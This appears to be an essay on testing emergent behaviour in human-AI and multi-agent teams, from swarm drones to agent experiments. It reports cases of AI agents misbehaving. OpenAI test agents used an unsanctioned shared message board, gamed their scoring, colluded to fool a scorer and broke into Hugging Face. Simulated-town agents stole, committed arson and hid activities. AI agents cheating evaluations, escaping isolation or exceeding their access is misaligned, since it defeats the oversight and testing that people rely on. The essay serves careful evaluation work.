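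According to Porter and colleagues, performance is fairly stable at moderate workloads and drops steeply at both extremes. Overloaded people abandon some tasks, which may include monitoring the machine. This need not be a disaster if the machine works well unsupervised. People with too little to do become bored or complacent, and may not be ready when they have to step in. Automation can also replace the work of doing a task with at least as much work managing the machine.

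Researchers often measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which Demir and colleagues used. A low score can accompany poor performance. In their first experiment, the teams who thought the pilot was synthetic reported less work and also did worse. Testers therefore need to measure performance too, with and without the machine. Porter and colleagues recommend busy scenarios to find the point at which people stop monitoring. They also recommend long trials with experienced users of the system to detect complacency, which rarely develops quickly.

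### Losing shared understanding

Team members can each do their job properly and still fail together if they understand the situation differently. Vickers and colleagues describe a rescue team in which a drone looks for survivors in a collapsed building, a robot carries them out and a medic treats them. Suppose the drone reports the nearest survivor first, but the medic thinks it reports the most badly injured first. The robot collects people in the order the drone reports them, and the medic prepares for the wrong patients while someone in urgent need waits in the rubble.

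Porter and colleagues suggest measuring shared understanding by comparing what team members believe at the same moment. Testers can read the machine's beliefs directly if its design allows, and can question the person during the task. They should give most weight to differences that affect decisions, so a disagreement about who is bleeding matters more than one about the exact position of a wall. People cannot always say what they based a decision on, so testers may also have to infer it from how people behave under different conditions.

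Testers can also check what members believe about each other. A medic who wrongly thinks the drone has information about a blocked staircase will see no reason to mention it. But more communication is not always better, because telling teammates what they already know wastes time.

### Whether people catch machine errors

Many systems depend on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, say that testers generally do not check effectively whether people do this, and often overlook the possibility that a person will overrule a correct machine. A machine that is 95% reliable may therefore be less reliable in use than one that is 90% reliable. For example, if a person catches one in five of the first machine's errors, 4 answers in 100 are still wrong. If the second machine's errors are easier to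 spot and the person catches four in five, only 2 in 100 are wrong.

We can use the counts from the seven medical studies to check both parts of the assumption. In the table below, "errors corrected" is the share of the machine's wrong answers for which the final decision was right. "Correct answers rejected" is the share of the machine's correct answers for which the final decision was wrong.

| Study | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Errors corrected | Correct answers rejected |
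|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Endoscopy: bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

The share of the machine's errors that clinicians caught ranged from 29% to 86%, but catching more did not guarantee a better result. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the machine's errors but also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. Because the correct answers were far more numerous, the radiologists made 249 right answers wrong and only 203 wrong answers right. The endoscopists who looked for bowel lesions corrected fewer than half of the errors but achieved synergy because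 they rejected few correct answers.

These studies probably overstate how well human oversight works. The clinicians examined every case themselves before seeing the machine's answer, and the machines were wrong often enough to keep them alert. A supervisor who watches a reliable system for hours has neither advantage, and Porter and colleagues note that people are notoriously bad at watching for rare events. They advise extreme scepticism when someone proposes human oversight as a late fix for a system's faults. A programme that relies on human control should have to show that the control works.

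Human oversight also becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as machines improve. Suppose a person catches half of a machine's errors. If the machine is 80% accurate, the person improves the result as long as they reject fewer than one in eight of its correct answers. If it is 99% accurate, they have to reject fewer than about one in 200. But errors that count equally towards accuracy can differ in how much harm they do, so a supervisor who rejects ten good recommendations and prevents one collision may still be worth having.

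## Why public discussion centres on bad surprises

People often complain that writing on AI now uses "emergent" to mean unexpected and harmful. In 2020, Porter and colleagues warned testers against using it as a synonym for "unexpected". A researcher could measure how common this usage is by taking a random sample of news articles containing the word and recording whether each effect came from interaction, whether anybody had predicted it, and whom it helped or hurt. The coverage of two episodes in 2026 is much weaker evidence, because the articles are not a random sample and the coverage does not directly measure how the word is used, but it does show what kinds of group behaviour attract attention.

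### A message board nobody had planned

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

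OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

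Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they started working together to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

They organised this effort themselves. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of the 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting shared equipment, but they still had conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to obtain information for the others.

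To decide which behaviour was emergent, we can imagine the same agents unable to communicate. Many would still have tried to cheat, since they usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. One might also have found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, as one agent did. But an isolated agent has nobody to give assignments to and no reason to wreck its own run to inform others, so the division of labour and the sacrifices were emergent. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

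The break-in is harder to classify. One agent found the first way to extract data, another reproduced the method and posted it, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. The scale of the attack clearly depended on the board, but a lone agent might have managed a smaller intrusion. A comparison run with the board blocked would help settle this, but the investigators could not do one because they had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. The agents that never found the board are not a fair baseline, because fewer of them had impossible tasks.

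The investigators also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They warn that the agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

It is also unclear how unexpected the attack was. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson writes that all of it was anticipated, because researchers had already warned that groups of agents could have dangerous abilities or goals that no member has alone. But these were general warnings, not predictions about this test, and the people who ran it had intended the agents to be isolated. Still, they could have known better. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and according to Anderson, the company had cleared an earlier board without noticing what it was.

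Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) begins with the organisation that the agents built, followed by the sacrifices. These are among the clearest emergent effects in the incident, and they harmed both Hugging Face and OpenAI. The article would not mislead readers about emergence, but it might give them an incomplete idea of it, because similar behaviour can also be useful. A company with a large legitimate project would welcome 700 agents that could divide up the work without help. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. The training that helps agents divide up legitimate work may therefore also have helped them divide up the attack.

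### Five towns with the same rules

The other episode concerns simulated towns built by Emergence AI, a New York company. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the May 2026 experiment, in which ten agents lived in each of five towns for up to 15 days. Their roles included scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. They needed energy to survive, could vote on laws at a town hall, and had more than 120 tools. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the tools included ways to do all three.

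The towns differed only in the underlying model. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four. "Crimes" in the table are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 |

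Some of these results are not emergent. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they did not take the actions needed to get energy, and each would presumably have died even if it had been alone in the town. A difference between the Grok and Gemini towns could likewise reflect how each model behaves regardless of the other agents around it.

The mixed town provides better evidence of interaction, because Claude agents behaved differently there without any change to their model. *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own account, reports that Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but turned to intimidation and theft when they lived with agents running on other models. They may have copied their neighbours, or they may have been trying to survive among agents that stole.

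This comparison also shows that the peace in the Claude town was partly emergent. Claude agents stole in one population but not in the other, so their honesty in the all-Claude town depended on their neighbours as well as on the model. The town's politics were emergent too, since one agent cannot hold a vote. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as a sign that voters are approving proposals as a formality, so the town was orderly but not a complete success.

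The experiment's figures come from one representative run of each set-up, though the company ran each more than once and says the broad pattern held. The newsletter aigovernancelead, in *Emergence World*, adds that the designers chose the tools and incentives, the towns were small, and nobody independent had audited the results. Arson was possible because the designers had supplied a tool for it. The agents should not have used the tool, because they had been told not to, but its presence makes the number of fires a poor guide to what agents would do in an office. Emergence AI says of its findings, "We do not present these as causal claims about the underlying models."

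The company draws less cautious conclusions from the experiment. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, said no amount of safeguards within the models would keep such systems predictable over time. He called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system stays within stated limits. Nitta may be right, but his company builds AI agents and orchestration systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that models alone are not enough. The experiment also varied only the model, so it did not test whether a verified safety layer would have prevented any of the crimes.

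### What the headlines kept

CoverageBook's *Emergence World* is an online collection of press coverage of the May experiment. Of the 37 headlines that appear to concern the experiment, 23 mention crime, death, destruction or collapse. Only three mention the order in the Claude town, and all three also mention the end of the Grok town. One of them, from Fortune (2026), describes Claude as the safest model and then mentions Grok's crimes and extinction. The collection is not a random sample, includes a few reprints, and has no named compiler.

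The articles were often more balanced than their headlines. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* has a headline about Grok ending the world, but its account of the results starts with Claude as the "star student". Gizmodo put Grok's crime spree in the headline and discussed Claude's stability and near-unanimous votes further down. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), by contrast, opens by saying that the result in all five worlds was chaos, which is false of the Claude town.

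Public discussion centres on bad surprises because they are more newsworthy than systems working normally. A town that burns down within a week makes a better story than one that passes 58 proposals. Grok's connection with Elon Musk probably drew attention too, since at least one headline used his name.

None of the 37 headlines uses the word "emergent", apart from the name of the company and its platform. The headlines are evidence that journalists prefer to report harmful group behaviour over the peaceful kind, but not evidence of what the word means to journalists or readers. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, does use the word, in the phrase "emergent harmful behaviors". The word "harmful" would be unnecessary there if "emergent" already meant harmful.

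### The "secret language"

Emergence AI published a second experiment in September 2026, with newer models and eight towns of ten agents each over 16 days. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that this time the researchers disturbed the towns with events such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

A finding about vocabulary drew the most attention. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, the share of messages the researchers could not understand rose within days to nearly 55% in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town. It reached 20% with DeepSeek and mostly stayed below 5% with Qwen and Mistral. The Grok town died out on the fourth day, as it had in May.

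Some of the invented terms had clear meanings. In the mixed town, agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean a check by someone with no stake in a dispute. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant that an agent had looked for a signal and confirmed there was none. Both ideas are useful to agents that have to decide what to believe.

Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) presented the agents' jargon as secret. La Nación went further and stated in its headline that the agents had invented a language to shut people out. But Nitta, quoted in the same article, says that people could see the agents' conversations and had trouble understanding them. Barkley mentions that agents also tried to conceal some of their activities, but that does not show that the jargon was meant to conceal anything.

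The SmarterArticles blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) argues that the agents were compressing ordinary language. In one of its examples, a Claude agent praises "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". "Cold" refers to disinterested checking, so the phrase describes a document that improved with each of three independent reviews, though it sounds like nonsense to anyone who doesn't know the term. Surgeons and sailors use similar shorthand. The post also points out that, as of late September, the company had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check how much of the language was recoverable.

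The press has made this mistake before. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained two programs to negotiate with each other but did not reward them for using normal English. The programs drifted into repetitive strings that worked for bargaining, and the researchers changed the training to keep the output readable. According to SmarterArticles, news reports turned this into a story about frightened engineers shutting down an AI that had invented its own language.

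A shared vocabulary is a very clear case of emergence, because a word is no use in conversation if only one agent understands it. This one gave the agents a quick way to ask for an independent check, but their supervisors could no longer follow up to about half of what they wrote. That is a serious problem even if nobody was hiding anything. Calling the vocabulary a "secret language" leaves out the benefit and misdescribes the harm. A supervisor who believes the agents are writing in code will look for a conspiracy, although a glossary might help more.

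### Researchers who look for harm, and some who do not

Safety researchers have their own reasons for concentrating on harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, sorts the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with compatible aims fail to act together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different aims damage one another or other people.
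- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when somebody needs them not to, as the sellers did in Anthropic's pricing game.

The report then lists seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. "Emergent agency" refers to new goals or abilities that appear in a group but not in its members. It isn't inherently bad, since a group of agents might be able to find a cure that none could find alone, but the report lists it as a risk factor.

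Hammond and colleagues set out to report on risks, so their choice of topic cannot show how the whole field divides its attention. Anderson's essay is more revealing because it comes very close to the definition of emergence. Anderson writes that a group may lack properties that its members have and may have properties that none of them has, and gives "dangerous capabilities" as an example of a new property. Yet Anderson also wants agents that can gain the benefits of coordination without secretly colluding, and mentions an Anthropic result that complicates the concern about dangerous capabilities. In that result, a coordinated group of agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately, for the same amount of text processed.

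Other researchers treat emergence more neutrally. Akkil and colleagues write that the same interaction at scale produces both coordinated problem-solving and collapse, and ask how to predict which will occur. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on emergent behaviour in groups of language models. It covers how conventions and norms arise from local conversations, and how social scientists can use such groups as a research tool, before it discusses safety.

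In swarm robotics, engineers set out to produce emergent behaviour. Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal showed in 2014 that 1,024 small robots could arrange themselves into shapes such as a star. Each robot could communicate only with nearby robots and estimate its distance from them. Robots at the edge of the crowd moved around it until they had entered the intended shape, then stopped. The star was emergent because no robot could form it alone, and the researchers would have considered it a failure if the star had not formed. As with Vega and Nowzari's rotating ring, they chose the group behaviour first and then looked for rules that would produce it.

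Swarm engineers and safety researchers therefore use the word for the same thing. They differ in what they hope to see, and largely in who controls the parts. The swarm engineers wrote the rules every robot followed. OpenAI's testers trained their agents but wrote no rules for how the agents should treat one another, because they were never supposed to meet.

### Does the focus on harm mislead?

Someone who thinks that the emphasis on bad surprises does damage could set out the argument like this:

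1. Most people hear about emergent behaviour through stories of harmful surprises.
2. They therefore come to use "emergent" to mean unexpected and harmful.
3. People who use the word that way do not recognise the useful interactions their own teams depend on as emergent.
4. Interactions that nobody recognises as emergent do not get tested.

Suppose a software company has one agent that writes code and another that reviews it. Customers depend on the reviewer catching the writer's mistakes, which is an effect of the two together. The company's testers list collusion, runaway costs and attempts to escape the system under "emergent behaviour" in their test plan, and they check for all three. Nobody measures how many of the writer's mistakes the reviewer catches, because a reviewer doing its job does not look like emergence. If both agents run on the same model, they may share blind spots, and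 the reviewer may catch far fewer mistakes than it did when testers tried it alone on human mistakes.

This account is plausible, but the evidence gets weaker at each step. The headlines about the simulated towns give some support to the claim about what people hear. There is little evidence that this changes what "emergent" means, since most of those headlines do not use the word. Helmer and colleagues found that testers generally fail to check whether people catch a machine's errors, so at least one important team effect goes unexamined. But they do not blame the word "emergent", and there are more ordinary explanations. Testing a team takes longer than testing a program, and it requires people who have other work to do.

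One defence of the focus on bad surprises is that useful interactions get plenty of attention under other names, and this seems right as far as it goes. Businesses talk about orchestration, Fan and colleagues measure collaboration gain, and Vaccaro and colleagues have pooled hundreds of measurements of human-AI teams without calling the results emergent. If the software company tests its reviewer under the heading "code quality", leaving it off a list of emergent behaviours does no harm. The label matters only when it decides who does the testing, for instance if a company gives everything "emergent" to a security team that looks only for attacks.

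The defender can also point out that harms may be large and hard to undo. Emergence AI can restart a town that has burned down, but Hugging Face could not undo the break-in. This is a reason to look for unknown dangers first, but it does not justify leaving the reviewing agent untested. If that agent stops catching mistakes, faulty code reaches customers, which is also a harm.

Finally, warnings can prompt precautions, though the record is mixed. Hammond and colleagues published their warning in 2025, but in July 2026 OpenAI still launched tens of thousands of agents that could reach one another through a shared store. Perhaps the warning was too general to act on. The account by Wijk and colleagues is far more specific. A tester who reads it knows to check every service that supposedly isolated agents share, and to find out how many of the tasks are impossible before setting them. A headline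 about killer chatbots offers no such guidance, although it may persuade somebody to fund the testing.

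## Showing that wanted emergent behaviour works

When a team depends on an emergent effect, somebody has to check that the effect will appear when the team needs it. Richard and colleagues describe the main challenge in testing emergence as showing that desirable behaviour is reliable and undesirable behaviour unlikely. They cite a 2020 literature review by Heather Wojton, Daniel Porter and John Dennis, *Test & Evaluation of AI-Enabled and Autonomous Systems*. According to the Test Science Research Document Library, the review makes no recommendations of its own. Porter and colleagues, a group that included Wojton, did recommend this aim in their report of the same year. Because the two documents share authors, they are not independent support for it, and the argument behind it matters more:

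1. The team's value depends on tactics that emerge from interaction between its members.
2. Tests of the members one at a time do not reveal whether those tactics work.
3. Small changes to the team or its surroundings can destroy them.
4. So the tactics need tests of their own.

### How strong the argument is

Teams may differ in how much of their value comes from emergence. American military doctrine has the services fight together because, as Porter and colleagues explain, their combined effect should exceed what they achieve separately. But a company whose agents each answer their own customers' emails may have a "multi-agent system" that relies on no emergence at all. Testers therefore have to find out how much a particular team depends on interaction before they spend money on validating it.

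The claim about testing members separately is stronger. Many swarm algorithms keep a drone idle until it receives a message from another drone, so a tester who flies one alone learns only that it can hover. Porter and colleagues predict that testing systems in pairs will not be enough either. For example, drone B may relay messages well for drone A or drone C alone but run out of radio time when serving both.

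There are exceptions, such as De Marzo and colleagues' formula, which uses tests of a single agent to predict whether a group will agree. A few group tests are enough to confirm such a formula, but nobody has one for most of the tactics that teams use.

The claim about small changes is the weakest. Porter and colleagues write that emergence can be delicate but report no measurements. Itkin's experiments support them, since adding a tally to a prompt changed how readily GPT-4o agents would agree in large groups. Other emergent effects are sturdier, including one described below that survived a moderate loss of communication. A safer claim is that some small changes destroy some tactics, and that testers often cannot tell which changes will do so without trying them.

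The conclusion still holds after this correction. If a team's value depends on a tactic, and tests of its members cannot show that the tactic works, testers need to test the tactic itself before anyone relies on it. Fragility affects how often they have to repeat that test.

### Choosing what to test

The claim that a swarm works is too vague to validate as a whole. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a dissertation by a US Navy commander at the Naval Postgraduate School, offers a way to break it down. Giles starts from the mission and divides it into phases, then tactics, plays and algorithms, whereas most earlier designers started from the behaviour of individual drones. The dissertation applies this hierarchy to three missions: a battle between two swarms, the interception of smugglers at sea, and disaster relief. Each mission goes through the same five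 phases, from preflight to postflight, and uses tactics from a list of 16 that includes efficient search, tracking and communication relay.

The tactic is a convenient level at which to test emergence. A whole mission can fail for reasons unrelated to how the agents interact, such as bad weather or a late launch, while an algorithm may determine only what one drone does next. Designers can also reuse a tactic in several missions, so they may be able to reuse the evidence about it if the conditions are similar.

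Suppose an earthquake has knocked out the phone masts in a town, and 25 drones fly in to carry rescuers' messages. The mission is disaster relief, the phase is the time the drones spend on station, and the tactic is communication relay. The play could be to spread out from the arrival point while staying in radio contact.

The designers could use the algorithm from *Simulating the Effect of Degraded Wireless Communications on Emergent Behavior* (Fraser, Hunjet and Szabo, 2017). Each drone broadcasts its position and finds its nearest neighbour. It moves away if the neighbour is less than 60 metres away, moves closer if the neighbour is more than 70 metres away, and otherwise stays put. No drone is programmed with the intended shape of the network, but the drones spread into a regular grid in which each can communicate with every other, directly or through its neighbours.

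### Effect, baseline and repetition

Once the testers have named the tactic, they write down the effect they expect and under what conditions. For the relay, they might require the 25 drones to cover at least 170,000 square metres within ten minutes and form a single connected network, in at least 90% of flights. The network must be connected because two separate groups of drones could cover enough ground but leave half the rescuers unable to reach the other half. The conditions might include the strongest wind, the most message traffic and the number of drones that may fail.

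A narrow claim like this is also easier to defend. Richard and colleagues reviewed existing test methods and concluded that these methods cannot support broad claims about how a system of AI agents will behave, but may support claims about a particular role in stated conditions as they mature.

The next step is to compare the swarm with a baseline in which the drones don't interact. With this algorithm, a drone that receives no messages stays where it is, so without communication the 25 drones would hover in their starting cluster. Each simulated drone covers a circle with a radius of 100 metres, or about 31,400 square metres, and a tight cluster covers little more than that. With perfect communication, the swarm covered about 179,700 square metres on average, so most of its coverage is emergent.

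A comparison with silent drones shows whether the effect is emergent, but silent drones are easy to outperform. To test whether the effect is worth having, the operator can compare it with giving each drone a fixed position before take-off. If the fixed positions cover just as much ground, coordination during the flight adds nothing in calm conditions and needs another benefit to justify it, such as closing the gap when a drone fails.

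Testers then have to repeat the flight. If the relay works in 19 flights out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%, so the relay could still fail a quarter of the time. If it works in 190 flights out of 200, the interval narrows to between 91% and 98%, which is enough to support the 90% requirement. Few programmes can afford 200 live flights, so most of the repetitions have to be simulated.

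Tests of AI agent teams need to be repeated even under identical conditions, because the same agents can act differently on the same task. Richard and colleagues describe running the task repeatedly with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory, and comparing the agents' steps as well as their final answers. Comparing steps is useful because a team can have a good overall success rate even when a particular step goes differently every time.

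### Removing and degrading parts

A tactic that works when nothing has failed may depend on a single component or radio link. Developers of neural networks already look for such dependence by disabling some of a network's units or corrupting its inputs. Porter and colleagues want testers to do the same to a whole system by degrading or removing entire modules.

If one of the 25 relay drones fails, coverage should fall by about 4% or less, since the others may move to fill the gap. A much larger loss would mean that the others depended on that drone. The loss of coverage can also understate the damage, because a drone in the middle may add little coverage but provide the only link between two halves of the network. Fraser and colleagues counted such drones and found none when communication was perfect, and an average well below one even when message traffic was heavy.

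They also degraded the communication itself. The drones shared one radio channel, so ordinary messages delayed or blocked the broadcasts that they used to position themselves. The researchers varied the amount of ordinary traffic and the number of position updates per second, and ran each setting ten times for ten simulated minutes. These are the averages for perfect communication and for two of the degraded settings:

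| Communication | Area covered (m²) | Steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 179,700 | 0.97 |
| 10 kilobytes of traffic per second per drone, 10 updates per second | 182,400 | 0.97 |
| 50 kilobytes of traffic per second per drone, 1 update per second | 152,400 | 0.55 |

"Steadiness" is the correlation between whether a drone adjusted its position in one second and whether it did so in the next. It is close to 1 when drones move outwards without interruption and then settle, and it drops when they keep stopping and starting.

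The lighter disruption did no measurable harm. The slightly larger area is probably chance, since the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error. The heavier disruption reduced coverage by about 15%. Drones discarded any position report more than two seconds old, so at one update per second a drone could lose track of a neighbour after missing about two reports in a row. A drone that had lost track of all its neighbours stood still, and the swarm ended up more bunched together. Sending updates more often reduced the problem.

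Even with the heavier disruption, the swarm covered almost five times as much ground as one drone, so it kept most of the emergent gain. It would still fall short of the required 170,000 square metres. Whether the tactic is "fragile" therefore depends partly on how much coverage the rescuers need.

With 10 kilobytes of traffic and one update per second, the swarm eventually covered about as much ground but took much longer. A tester who measured only the final area would have passed the swarm, even though rescuers would have waited longer for a signal. Steadiness was also much lower in this setting, which suggests that measuring it could reveal a problem that measuring coverage does not.

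Fraser and colleagues interpret steadiness as a sign of how much emergence is present. This seems to overstate what steadiness shows, because a drone that flew outwards for five minutes on a timer and then stopped would move just as steadily without any interaction. The measure is useful because each drone can calculate it from its own record, but it does not replace the baseline.

The same approach works for software. In the earlier example, where one agent writes code and another reviews it, testers could plant 100 known mistakes in the writer's code and count how many the reviewer catches. They could also check whether the result holds when the reviewer gets an incomplete description of the task, or when both agents run on the same model. To decide what to plant, they could use a list of 14 ways teams of agents fail, which Richard and colleagues take from work by Cemri and colleagues.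 The list covers faulty specifications, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking of results.

### Live tests with people

A simulation can only reveal problems that its designers made possible. In the relay simulation, drones could occupy the same point in space, so no number of runs would have revealed a collision. The simulation also did not include an operator who recalls six drones at once because their batteries are low, or rescuers who all gather in one street.

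Live tests also show whether the measured effect matters to the people who need it. Coverage is a proxy for communication, so testers in a live trial could measure how many of the rescuers' messages arrive within a minute, with and without the swarm. If coverage is good but messages still arrive late, the swarm has met its written requirement but failed validation.

Porter and colleagues propose a regular joint exercise in which autonomous systems from different services operate together and with the people who will use them. Testers would let encounters happen without planning each one, record what happened, and then check whether their simulations produce the same behaviour in the same circumstances. If the relay covers 175,000 square metres in simulation but 120,000 in the air, hundreds of successful simulated runs become weak evidence of how it will perform in flight.

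This plan requires recording equipment in every system, because people could not write down all the interactions. It is also a poor way to find the causes of odd behaviour, because so much varies during an exercise that testers will usually have to reproduce the behaviour in a more controlled test.

Somebody also has to pay for and organise the tests. If an Air Force programme tests its drones with an Army vehicle, and the Army programme tests the same vehicle with the same drones, they largely duplicate each other's work. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest a central body for most emergence testing, with individual programmes adding detailed tests. It would also make better use of the few people who understand both AI and simulation.

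### Why 266 against 21 misleads

Anthropic's search for software flaws shows what can go wrong when a comparison lacks the right baseline. The company gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents the same instructions, a virtual computer each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reports were both new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic used its standard method, in which agents work independently and each searches an assigned part of the code.

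The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. That is nearly 13 times as many, but the cooperating agents also used about four times as many tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. The cooperating agents could search anywhere in the projects, whereas Anthropic had told the independent agents to focus on certain core directories. About half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories.

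| | Cooperating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | about 5 | 3.2 |

Adjusting for tokens reduces the advantage from a factor of 13 to 3. Counting only the core directories reduces it further, to about 1.5, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable there. With only 21 flaws in the independent group, chance could easily explain much of the remaining gap.

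The last row also understates the cooperating agents' performance a little, because it counts the tokens they spent searching elsewhere but not the flaws they found there. These figures don't show how much cooperation contributed. Measuring that would require a trial of 45 agents with the same instructions, the same number of tokens and the same freedom to search, but no forum. Because the agents are copies of one model, they might all search the same files and report the same flaws. In that case, the forum would have helped by spreading the agents out, much as a radio link helps two search drones. If they still found about 266 different flaws, the advantage came from letting them choose where to look.

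The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so each found some that the other missed. Someone who wants to fix as many flaws as possible could reasonably run both, regardless of how much the forum contributed. The experiment is weak evidence for Anthropic's prediction that specialised, coordinated agents will eventually do better than uncoordinated search, though that may well happen.

### Coordination changes with the model

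In the search for flaws, one agent's oversight did not spoil another agent's work. Building a large program together is harder, because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of agents to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared store of code. The company varied the model, the size of the group (up to 80 agents) and the instructions. One set of instructions only told the agents to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent chief executive.

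Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that the group merged into the main version of the game. It also measured code sharing, meaning how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, with more weight on files that the agent had mostly written itself. For example, if an agent wrote 80% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its code-sharing score is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.28. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

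The models coordinated in very different ways:

| Models | Worked on shared files | Merged most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Hardly | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes |

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. A tester who measured only merged changes would have concluded that these agents had learned to collaborate, although they had mostly learned to avoid one another's work. That may be a sensible way to work, but it would not suit a company that needs agents to improve one another's code.

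The instructions made little difference. The choice of model mattered far more, though a manager might expect a clear hierarchy to improve coordination. These results also support the claim that changes can destroy a tactic, although replacing a model is not a small change inside the system. It may look small to the operator, who edits one line in a settings file. A company whose process depended on agents sharing files could lose that behaviour by moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, even as its share of merged changes rose.

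None of this produced a good game. Every version had a baffling interface and ran at a speed unsuited to people. Sonnet 5 did well on both measures of coordination but did not achieve the purpose of the coordination, so a validation has to include an effect that users care about.

After a change of model or membership, somebody has to decide how much to retest. Porter and colleagues would base the decision on the risk and on how fragile the emergent behaviour has proved, which removal tests help to show. They see no clear way to make this retesting thorough, cheap and quick. For agents that change through use, Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the system the testers approved and regularly giving it some of the same inputs as the system in service. If the two begin to behave differently, the original evidence may no longer apply.

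### AERoS and the American guidebooks

Engineers have begun to turn these ideas into formal methods. *AERoS* (Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms), published by Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues in 2023, presents one for robot swarms. It adapts AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components in autonomous systems. AERoS has six stages, in which engineers define the scope of the safety case, derive safety requirements for the emergent behaviour, manage the data they will need, design the behaviour, verify it against the requirements, and deploy it.

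The researchers illustrate the method with robots that run a public cloakroom, storing visitors' belongings and bringing them back. One requirement might be that the robots never block an exit. A single robot might pass an exit in two seconds, but ten robots queuing for the same shelf could block it for minutes. The requirement therefore has to apply to the whole swarm. Engineers then have to derive rules from it that each robot can follow, and verify the result with all the robots running.

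AERoS helps mainly by connecting the tests to an assurance case, where someone has to explain why results for a simulated swarm support a claim about the real one. Its purpose is safety assurance, and a swarm can be safe without being useful, for example if the robots block no exits because they never leave their charging points. Anyone who depends on the cloakroom also needs a requirement for how quickly people get their coats back, and a comparison with robots that do not coordinate.

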